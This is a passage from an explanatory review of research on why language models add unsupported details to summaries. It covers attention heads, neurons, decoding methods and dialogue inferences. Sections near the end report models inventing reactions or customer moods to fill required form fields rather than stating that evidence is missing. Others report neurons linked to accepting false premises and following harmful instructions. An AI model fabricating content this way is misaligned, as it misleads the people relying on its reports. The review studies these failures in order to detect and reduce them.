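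LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so the bias must arise before fine-tuning. Telling models to ignore memorized information made little difference. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) instead proposes using the bias, by having the model generate factual variants of a question and treating its answers to them as extra evidence.

Because of attestation bias, a model writing a summary might treat a familiar detail as part of the source, though these experiments tested only judgments. A language model used to detect additions might also accept one because it is true. This could be one reason Vectara's simple judge missed so many of DeepSeek-R1's additions, but Vectara did not test that explanation.

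### Recent models and misleading associations

In a July 2026 study, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on questions in which a familiar association pointed to the wrong answer.

In one test, the models had to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both and a final fact that ruled one out. The researchers asked 2,925 such questions, first with only the two names and then with a full profile of each scientist. These are the error rates with the models' reasoning turned off or set low:

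| Model | Names only | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 3.4% |

The models made many of the errors despite having the relevant knowledge. In 58 percent of GPT-5.2's errors and 61 percent of Claude's, the model answered correctly when asked directly about the deciding fact for each scientist.

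Summarizing is closer to the test with profiles, because the prompt includes the source. The results suggest that in recent models, an association rarely overrides a fact that the prompt states clearly. In BART, this happened for more than a quarter of the Asian names, although that was a different task.

Models did worse when the prompt only implied the deciding fact. In one example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 such everyday questions, the error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT-5.2, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

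Hu and colleagues explain these failures with a mathematical model in which the association that was more frequent in training determines the answer. That result assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which a critic would probably dispute. The experiments can't confirm the role of frequency because the researchers had no access to the training data. Every language model tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone doesn't explain the failures.

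### Prior knowledge is also needed to understand the source

One objection to suppressing prior knowledge is that a model needs it to understand the source. A reader of the boiler note has to know that landlords arrange repairs to see why someone is coming on Thursday. Filippova gives the example of a table that lists a person's position as midfielder and club as Juventus. The table doesn't include the fact that the person plays soccer, but a biography that left this out would be poor.

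Suppressing prior knowledge can also remove correct details. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) give an example in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, with a passage that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

For example, suppose "Michael Gambon" has a probability of 0.70 with the passage and 0.80 without it, while "Richard Harris" has 0.25 and 0.05. At α = 1, the formula gives them scores of 0.61 and 1.25, respectively. These values are illustrative, but in general, the more confidently a model already knows a fact, the less the fact's score gains from appearing in the source.

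In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 when passages contradicted what the models had learned, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. *AdaCAD* (2024) also found that context-aware decoding did worse than greedy decoding on most question-answering datasets, but not on one designed to contradict models' knowledge.

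All of these tests used short answers. Tao and Agrawal also had three models summarize dialogues and scored the summaries with AlignScore, an entailment detector:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8 billion parameters) | 68.9 | 64.6 | 71.0 |

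Context-aware decoding helped both Llama models but made Ministral's summaries less faithful. At each token, the selective method chooses between the model's predictions with and without the source. It uses a contrastive formula only when neither is clearly right, which happened for about 1 to 2 percent of tokens in question answering. Tao and Agrawal conclude that the important decision is when to trust prior knowledge.

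*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) reinforces content that the source supports rather than subtracting the model's prior. It did well on news summaries, but methods that suppress prior knowledge often still did better when a passage directly contradicted what the model had learned. Reinforcement therefore seems suited to additions like "an engineer", where the note contains a supported alternative but nothing that contradicts the addition.

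Lee and colleagues avoid most of the harm by keeping any answer that appears in the passage and applying contrastive decoding only to the others. Their method raised scores by 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on the ordinary passages wrong. But a summarizer that paraphrases could not rely on matching words. It would need to check whether the passage entails each statement, and its choices would be only as reliable as that check.

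## What happens inside the network

Comparing a model's predictions with and without the source shows that prior knowledge affects a summary, but not which parts of the network supply that knowledge or how the network processes the source. With open models, researchers can study this by reading the numbers the network computes as it writes, and by changing them to see how that affects the output.

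### A running sum

Today's language models are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads and a feed-forward network add to it.

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token. When the model writes a summary, the source can influence the next word only through these heads. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which several studies below use, has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers.

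A feed-forward layer processes each token's list separately. It contains thousands of neurons, units that each respond to some pattern in the list by adding something to it. Researchers usually treat these layers as the main store of learned associations, such as the one between broken boilers and engineers.

After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, each token's score is therefore a sum of contributions from the heads, the feed-forward layers and the numbers the list started with. The scores below are illustrative, leave out the starting numbers and again treat "an engineer" as a single step:

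| Continuation of "who will send" | From attention heads | From feed-forward layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "someone" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| "an engineer" | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so "an engineer" is about 1.5 times as likely as "someone" (e^(2.6 − 2.2) ≈ 1.5). The attention heads shift the scores toward "someone", the word in the note, but the feed-forward layers shift them toward "an engineer" by a larger amount.

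These roles are less separate in real networks. The feed-forward layers can respond to the boiler only after an attention head has brought information about it over from the note.

### Heads that copy from the source

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy text from the input. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence could answer. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

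For each word the model wrote in its answer, the researchers checked which input token each attention head weighted most heavily. If that token was in the hidden sentence and matched that word, they counted it as copied by that head. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied, averaged over many tests.

The study covered models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families. About 3 to 6 percent of their attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and roughly half or more scored zero.

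The researchers then disabled heads and repeated the test. With the top 50 retrieval heads off, about 5 percent of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. With some retrieval heads off, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them off, the model wrote a fluent sentence recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

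A more realistic test used questions about recent news articles. Disabling retrieval heads in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters lowered its F1 score by 9.2 percent in one condition and 23.1 percent in another, while disabling random heads had no significant effect. Disabling either kind of head hardly affected the model's performance on questions it answered directly from memory.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the heads. It shows that an addition can arise when the copying fails and the rest of the network supplies a plausible substitute. But Wu and colleagues tested question answering, and they gave a head credit only for copying a word exactly. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same criterion. A retrieval head could account for "Thursday" in the boiler summary, but by that criterion no head could get credit for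 "engineer", or for a fair paraphrase such as "broken", since neither word is in the note.

The copying heads appear to come from pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in models made from it, including chat models. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1.

### How much attention goes to the source

If a model adds details when it draws too little on the source, its attention weights might reveal this as it writes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this idea. For each head and each new token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

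lookback ratio = A(source) / [A(source) + A(summary)]

A(source) is the head's average attention weight per source token, and A(summary) is its average per token of the summary so far. Suppose the source has 40 tokens, the summary has 10, and a head puts 60 percent of its attention on the source and 40 percent on the summary. The averages are 0.015 and 0.040, so the ratio is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.040), or 0.27. If the head puts 90 percent on the source and 10 percent on the summary, the ratio is 0.69.

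The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages and judged only about half of the summaries free of them. They then trained a simple classifier to predict these marks from the lookback ratios of all 1,024 attention heads.

The table gives its results on summaries as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faithful passage above a random unfaithful one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

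| Training examples | Passages marked in advance | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Other summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| Answers to questions | 0.853 | 0.661 |

The windows are closer to real use, where nobody has marked the suspicious passages beforehand. On the windows, a detector trained on answers was only moderately useful for summaries, though it did better than classifiers that used the model's internal states directly (0.561 to 0.583).

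A higher share of attention on the source predicted supported text for some heads and unsupported text for others, and the detector needed both kinds of head to work well. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the summary faithful to the source while others keep it consistent with itself, but they didn't test this.

They also used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model sampled eight candidate continuations, each eight tokens long, and the program kept the one with the best detector score. On XSum articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. In one case, the summary from ordinary greedy decoding included an invented sum of $100 million, and the guided summary did not. Choosing among candidates with the internal-state classifiers brought no improvement, so the gain came from the attention signal and not just from having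 eight attempts.

This makes the lookback ratio a useful predictor, and *LEMON* (2026), a more recent method for monitoring models through their attention, still uses it. But the result doesn't establish that low attention to the source causes additions, because the program selected text without changing any attention weights. Additions could instead cause the low attention. Once the boiler summary contains "an", the note is little help in choosing the next word, so the model may attend to it less.

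### Separating the source from stored knowledge

A low lookback ratio doesn't show what the feed-forward layers are doing. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses separate scores for the influence of the attention heads and that of the feed-forward layers.

For each attention head, the external context score measures how similar the internal state of the token being written is to the average last-layer state of the 10 percent of source tokens that the head attends to most. A high score means that the new token is close in meaning to those source tokens.

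The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The researchers convert the running sum into next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero if the probabilities are the same.

Both scores were tested on Llama 2 7B using RAGTruth, a human-labeled collection of news summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher average external context scores in faithful outputs than in unfaithful ones. Later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in unfaithful outputs. The heads whose scores best predicted faithfulness also tended to be copying heads.

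These are correlations, and neither score identifies an addition directly. "Heating" is close in meaning to "boiler", so it could get a high external context score even though the note doesn't support it. The second score ignores the direction of a change. If a layer raises "an engineer" from 40 to 60 percent and lowers "someone" from 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.02 (in natural logarithms), and it would be the same if the layer had done the reverse.

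Sun and colleagues also intervened in the network, adding noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplifying the later feed-forward layers while the model processed faithful outputs. Both changes made those outputs less probable, and had a larger effect than the same changes to other heads and layers. This shows that the selected heads and layers matter for producing faithful text, though it doesn't measure how often the altered model would have added unstated details.

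In a more direct test, researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later feed-forward layers whenever the combined scores indicated a risk. GPT-4o judged the resulting outputs more truthful for three Llama models. The main results combine summaries with the other tasks, so the benefit for summaries alone is unclear.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads usually attend to the right parts of the source, and that the network more often loses the information afterwards. A related signal appears when a text contradicts what a model has learned. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that the internal states for contradictory and familiar statements form separate clusters, which are generally more distinct in later layers. That study tested question answering, and its signal wouldn't flag "an engineer", which contradicts nothing in the note.

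### Reading correctly and inferring too much

Translation models sometimes produce sentences that have almost nothing to do with the original. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) tests whether a method that detects these translations also works on summaries.

The method uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport, to compare attention over the source tokens with evenly spread attention. The distance is the least work needed to spread the attention evenly, where work is the amount of attention moved times the number of places it moves. If a source has four tokens and all the attention is on the first, a quarter has to move one place, a quarter two places and a quarter three, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.5. If the attention is already evenly spread, the distance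 is 0.

One study examined 3,414 translations from German to English by an older type of model. When a translation was completely detached from the original, attention tended to stay on the same few tokens from the first step, whereas in correct translations it moved around. The Wasserstein distance detected the completely detached translations with an AUROC of 0.937, and a measure of how consistently attention returned to one position did so with 0.957. For partly detached translations, the figures were 0.629 and 0.672.

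On 1,116 news summaries, the distance was a weak signal. With T5-base, a small and now old model, it reached a balanced accuracy of 57.2 percent on one collection and 57.6 percent on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold on the same summaries they used for the test. MiniCheck, a trained entailment detector, scored 69.9 and 74.3 percent.

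Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing failure to find the right content from misuse of it. A summarizer may attend to the right passage and then infer details that aren't in it. This fits the boiler summary, where the model had to read about both the boiler and the promised visit to infer "an engineer". *ReDeEP* similarly concludes that information is mostly lost after the heads have attended to it.

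However, the study didn't measure where attention went in each unfaithful summary, so misuse of content remains an interpretation. The weak result could also have other causes. The translation model wrote the translations that the researchers studied, whereas T5 only processed summaries written by various systems. The researchers also averaged attention across all heads in a layer, which may have canceled out some of the signal, because Chuang and colleagues found that heads can point in opposite directions.

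The result is also compatible with the lookback ratio. In the models Onyshchuk and colleagues used, the measured attention covers only the source and always adds up to 1, so their distance measures how that attention is spread. The lookback ratio instead compares attention to the source with attention to the summary. Both studies measured correlations, and a model could pass either test by attending closely to the whole note and still write "an engineer".

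### Neurons associated with hallucination

Attention weights show which parts of the text a head draws on, but not how the feed-forward neurons process that information. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for individual neurons whose activity predicts a false answer.

The researchers asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured each neuron's contribution at the words of the answer:

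contribution = size of what the neuron adds / size of what its whole layer adds

A classifier trained to separate wrong answers from right ones, with a penalty for using more neurons, selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand. On new trivia questions it was 70 to 84 percent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers built on random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, for most models, on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on questions about invented things was 43 percent, worse than guessing.

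To test cause and effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons make models favor compliance with the user over accuracy.

This result doesn't carry over simply to summaries. In one of the tests, the models received a text with false information, such as an untrue claim about Marie Curie, and answers that followed the text counted as over-compliance. But a faithful summary of that text would have to repeat the claim, so suppressing these neurons might both reduce guessing and make a summarizer less likely to follow its source. None of the experiments measured additions to summaries.

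Gao and colleagues also tested when the neurons acquire this role. They applied the classifiers trained on finished assistants to the corresponding base models, and every classifier still separated right from wrong answers better than chance. In most models, later training had also changed the selected neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. These results suggest that the signal develops during pretraining. Base models and assistants may still add details at different rates, because later training could change how much the same neurons influence the output.

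Two studies in 2026 narrowed these claims. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the subject area they were trained on but only 0.563 in others. The six areas included trivia, moral judgments and security flaws in code, and the study counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Some of the poor transfer may reflect this broad definition, since misjudging the tone of a financial news sentence is unlike inventing a fact.

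Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026). The selected neurons again predicted wrong answers, but 19 of the 22 in the general model behaved very much like neurons the classifier had left out. The method had apparently picked a few neurons from larger groups that behave alike.

Switching off nine of the selected neurons lowered the general model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. Switching off the selected neurons thus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than switching off random ones. The selected neurons are useful for predicting errors in question answering, but the evidence that they cause those errors is weak.

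### Features that fire before an invented detail

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a model's internal state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a single recognizable kind of content.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to detect unsupported text. A detector trained on features from Llama 2 7B reached an AUROC of 0.819 on the summaries in RAGTruth. The same model, when asked to reason step by step about whether a summary was faithful, scored 0.492, no better than guessing. The network's internal state therefore contained information about faithfulness that was missing from its written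 verdicts.

The signal was partly specific to the task. A detector trained on answers to questions scored 0.708 on summaries, and one trained on texts written from structured data scored 0.539.

The researchers used some of this information to mark suspicious words in Llama 2 7B's outputs, then asked the model to revise those outputs. In a sample of 45 outputs from all three tasks, human judges found hallucinations in 71 percent of the originals and 56 percent of the revisions. When the model received only a general warning, without marked words, the rate was 62 percent.

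One feature in Llama 3.1 8B, number 22790, tends to become active just before an unsupported number or date. For example, it was active at "of" in the phrase "at the age of" when the source gave no age. That might suggest that the feature causes the invention, in which case suppressing it should help. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite when they changed its value and let the model continue:

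| Value of the feature | After "at the age of" | After "scheduled to be released" |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | "30" | "in 2016" |
| 0 | "25" | "in the future" |
| 20 | "an unspecified age" | "in an unspecified time frame" |

Raising the feature removed the invented age and date, so it seems to act more like a warning that a value is missing than a source of false values. These are only two examples, and a setting of 20 may be far outside the feature's normal range. In Llama 2 13B, a feature that responds to invented opening hours and ratings usually became active only once the invented detail was appearing, too late to prevent it.

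Xiong and colleagues don't establish when feature 22790 developed. Cavus and colleagues cite a study by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown people and things in a base model. The same features also affected the chat model made from that base model. Together with the results on retrieval heads and neurons, this suggests that pretraining creates much of the machinery for copying details and for detecting that one is missing. But a phrase like "at the age of" needs a number after it, whether or not the source gives one.

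## How summaries fill gaps in the source

Gap-filling, such as supplying a likely age after "at the age of" when the source gives none, differs from recalling a fact about the subject. A model can expand "Mr Juncker" to "Jean-Claude Juncker" because it learned the politician's name in training. Its training text contained nothing about Dana's boiler, so it can't have recalled "an engineer" from the event. It has to combine details in the note (a failed boiler, a landlord, a promised visit) with general knowledge about repairs. Both processes use prior knowledge, but models can also fill gaps about private people and unpublished conversations. The first names that models guessed from the footballer Leahy's surname fall somewhere between recall and gap-filling.

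### Why sources leave gaps

People leave out what their listener already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice made this a principle of cooperative conversation in 1975. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as their listener needs and no more. For example, two parents arranging who will pick up their son don't mention that he is their son.

An outsider reading a summary of their conversation doesn't know who the child is, so the writer must either leave his name unexplained or work out the relationship from hints.

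Readers also fill gaps, usually without noticing, by making what psychologists call bridging inferences. The boiler note doesn't state what "the two earlier invoices" were for, but most readers will assume they were bills for the earlier repairs. That inference normally stays in the reader's head, but a summary that mentions "two repair bills" presents it as part of the note.

### Circumstantial inferences in dialogue

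Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, measured how often models turn such hints into statements. They used short chats that linguists wrote for research, from the SAMSum collection, and everyday spoken conversations, from DialogSum. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarized each dialogue from a one-line instruction with no examples.

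Two linguists who work as fact-checkers marked every phrase that misrepresented the dialogue or had no support in it. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked phrases by type. The researchers compared these annotations with existing annotations of summaries by older models fine-tuned to summarize dialogues.

In one SAMSum chat, Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy has to work late too, and points out that Tuesdays are Greg's days for the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Almost any reader would guess the same, but neither Greg nor Betsy says so, and Johnny could be Betsy's son from an earlier relationship.

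The researchers call this a circumstantial inference, a detail that the conversation suggests without direct evidence. Some of these guesses are weaker than others. In another chat, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, Cameron's reply begins with "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter. Ferracane and colleagues suggest that Cameron had no reason to mention a relationship that both speakers already knew about. But people also call their partners "honey", so Peyton could be Cameron's partner instead.

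About 23 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, a lower rate than any of the older models had. But circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38 percent of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca combined, compared with 1 percent of the errors by BART, the most consistent of the older models. More than half of BART's errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not".

An earlier study found errors in fewer than 5 percent of GPT-3's news summaries. The studies used different models and annotators, but Grice's maxim suggests one possible reason for the difference in error rates. Journalists explain who people are because they write for strangers, while friends in a chat don't.

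### Why better models make more of these inferences

Other types of error becoming rarer cannot explain most of the rise in circumstantial inferences from 1 to 38 percent of errors. If the number of circumstantial inferences had not increased, total errors would have had to fall to about one thirty-eighth of their old level. But GPT-4 still made errors in 23 percent of its summaries, so even if every BART summary had been faulty, the proportion of faulty summaries would have fallen only to about a quarter. Unless BART's faulty summaries each contained far more errors, the newer models must also make circumstantial inferences more often.

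This makes sense because the inference takes some skill. A model has to work out that Greg and Betsy share the trips to kindergarten before it can conclude that Johnny is their son. A weaker model is more likely to misunderstand the conversation. The newer models' summaries were also often longer and more interpretive, which gave the models more places to add such details.

These errors are hard for detectors to find. The table gives balanced accuracy over all types of error, so guessing would score 50 percent:

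| Detector | Older models' summaries | GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT with one general prompt | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with a prompt for each error type | 75.6% | 70.3% |

Some of the scores below 50 percent may be due to poorly chosen thresholds, which the researchers set using a tenth of the data. The last method did best partly because one of its prompts includes a definition of circumstantial inference and a request for examples of it. Even so, its F1 score was only 0.33 for identifying the exact unsupported phrases in the newer models' summaries.

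GPT-4 and Alpaca are now old models. In a more recent study, *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries and was instructed to be faithful and concise. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3 percent of the summaries. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's 23 percent, because the newer study's categories are stricter and include reporting remarks in the wrong order.

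Two of the categories cover additions. In one, the summary attributes a statement to someone who never made it. In the other, it adds an explanation that isn't in the source, such as a reason for a request. The researchers illustrate the second type with an invented summary in which someone asks for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". Both types occurred mostly at the end of the summary, where the model often added a comment of its own.

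None of the 192 summaries guessed a speaker's gender or any other part of their identity. Ramnath and colleagues suggest this is because the conversations label the speakers only "Human" and "Assistant". They had seen such guesses in SAMSum, where speakers have names. This fits the idea that models fill gaps only when the source contains a hint, although the researchers also credit the summarizer's quality.

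More capable judges have improved only slightly on the older detectors. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached a balanced accuracy of about 73 percent on added explanations, but 63 and 65 percent, respectively, on statements that no speaker had made.

### Spare room in the length budget

Hints explain which details a model can add, but not why it adds them. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why training could encourage additions. They study a model that reads a long text piece by piece and keeps a running summary with a fixed maximum length. A second model then uses only the summary to answer questions or continue a conversation.

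Let x be the source, z the summary and a the answers that the second model needs. H stands for entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for next-token predictions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward depends only on how well the summary predicts the answers, so training tries to make H(a | z) as small as possible.
2. The answers contain far less information than the summary has room for. Five questions with four options each need at most 10 bits. With an illustrative vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token summary could hold about 8,300.
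3. Suppose the summary consists of a needed part u, which the model takes from the source, and a filler part v, which it makes up on the basis of u alone. The filler has no effect on the reward, because H(a | u, v) = H(a | u).
4. Since the reward doesn't determine the filler, something else must. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a model for drifting away from its earlier behavior, so the filler will tend to be text that the model already found likely.
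5. This filler is fluent and goes well with the needed part, but it contains no further information about the source. In terms of mutual information, I(z; x) = I(u; x).

If the reward for summarizing the boiler note depended only on the day of the visit, "Thursday" would earn the full reward, and adding "an engineer" would not reduce it.

The argument shows only that a model could add ungrounded text without losing any reward. It assumes that the model uses up its budget instead of stopping early, which is more likely if the reward also favors length. It also assumes that the model generates filler without using the source again. In practice, the source is still in the model's context, and the most likely filler may be another true detail from it.

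Jeong and colleagues propose adding a grounding reward, which is higher when the source makes the summary's tokens more probable. Other researchers use the same comparison, with and without the source, to measure prior knowledge, so this reward too could favor additions such as "heating" that the source's topic makes likely.

They tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the summarizer. In one task it read scientific papers and had 500 tokens for its notes. In the other it followed conversations with a simulated user and had 1,024 tokens to describe the user's state of mind and needs. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into claims and checked each one. These are the shares of claims that it did not find supported:

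| Training of the summarizer | Papers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| Reward for the final task | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Task reward and reward for predicting the answers | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| Both of these and the grounding reward | 2.5% | 8.3% |

Leaving out the grounding reward raised the share of unsupported claims in summaries of conversations from 8.3 to 10.2 percent, as the argument predicts, but lowered it in summaries of papers. The model that had only a prompt did worst on conversations, so these results give no sign that rewarding usefulness made the summarizer invent more than before.

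For conversations, the grounding reward also seems to have lowered the share of unsupported claims by adding supported claims rather than removing unsupported ones. It raised the average number of supported claims per summary from 22.0 to 40.3. Together with the percentages, this implies about 2.5 unsupported claims per summary without the grounding reward and 3.6 with it. These figures are rough because they combine two averages.

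The summaries of papers may have added so few unstated details because a paper of about 12,000 tokens contains more than enough true detail to fill a 500-token summary. The conversation summaries, however, had to follow a set form with ten headings, which included the user's mood, expertise and remaining patience. People seldom state these things, so the model had to infer them.

### Whether shorter summaries add less

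If models add details when they have spare room, a tighter length limit should reduce the additions. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, compared summaries of 100 Arabic texts with and without a 50-word limit. Five language models judged whether each summary was accurate. The share of "inaccurate" verdicts was 7.20 percent without the limit and 5.04 percent with it, and the researchers recommend length limits as a simple way to make summaries more faithful.

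The results for each judge are much less encouraging. The unlimited condition included one extra summarizer, so the table covers only the five that took part in both:

| Judge | No limit | 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Jais (70 billion parameters) | 17.8% | 18.2% |

The whole net improvement comes from Llama's judgments, since the small changes for the other four judges cancel out. Llama may have detected real errors that the others missed, or it may just have been harsher on long summaries. Alotaibi and colleagues informally checked about 100 outputs from each experiment, but they didn't collect human labels that could settle this.

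Even if every judge agreed on a drop, it could be just because shorter summaries make fewer claims. If the spare-room explanation is right, the extra claims in a long summary should also be worse than the rest.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, provide some evidence that unsupported details are more common near the end of long summaries. They had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, split the summaries into small factual claims, and scored each claim by its best match in the source. They then divided each summary into five equal parts. For Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of the 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the average scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61.

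Most of the models showed a similar decline in support toward the end of their summaries. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the last part of the summary was often supported about as well as the other parts. The decline also appeared in summaries of 100 to 200 words, but was steeper in longer ones. The length of the source made little difference.

Summaries can avoid this decline. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6. However, the scoring method may exaggerate the models' decline, because a closing sentence that correctly combines several passages can get a low score.

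Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary gets longer, a model may attend more to its own text and less to the source. They favor this explanation over spare room. Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention was about even. This matches the difference in the two models' scores, but it is a correlation based mainly on those models.

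The researchers also tried several remedies on 7,000-token articles. A form of context-aware decoding raised Llama's scores in the first four parts but left the last part at 0.64. Summarizing the article in sections and merging the results raised the last part's score to 0.75. The late decline therefore seems to depend less on prior knowledge than on how the model works through a long source. These results don't show whether the cause is the model's attention to the source or spare room in the summary, because working in sections gives the model both a shorter text to attend to and fresh material for each part.

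### Forms with fields the source cannot fill

A form creates a more obvious gap than a length budget does. Suppose a letting agency has a model enter the boiler note into a repair record with the fields "fault", "visit date" and "trade required". The note includes the fault and the visit date but not the trade, so the third field has no correct value, although "heating engineer" would be a plausible entry.

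Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by keeping the input the same and changing only the format of the answer. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a value in every field and had no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction:

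| Model | Prose | Form with the option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. From the same post, it almost never invented a reaction in prose but always invented one in the form without the option. The last column partly reflects the test's design, though, because a model given this form can avoid inventing a reaction only by breaking the required format. Haiku broke it every time and Opus in 39 of 53 trials, which would cause an error in any software that requires a completed form.

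The middle column is more informative about the models' tendencies, because there the form allowed an honest answer. The open models still invented a reaction in 60 to 100 percent of trials. The form isn't always the cause, since Sonnet invented a reaction just as readily in prose.

A second test used customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the required field for the customer's mood in all 20 trials, with entries such as "frustrated", apparently because the ticket was marked high priority and the customer had already been in touch three times. This is the same kind of inference as turning Dana's email about a third breakdown into a complaint.

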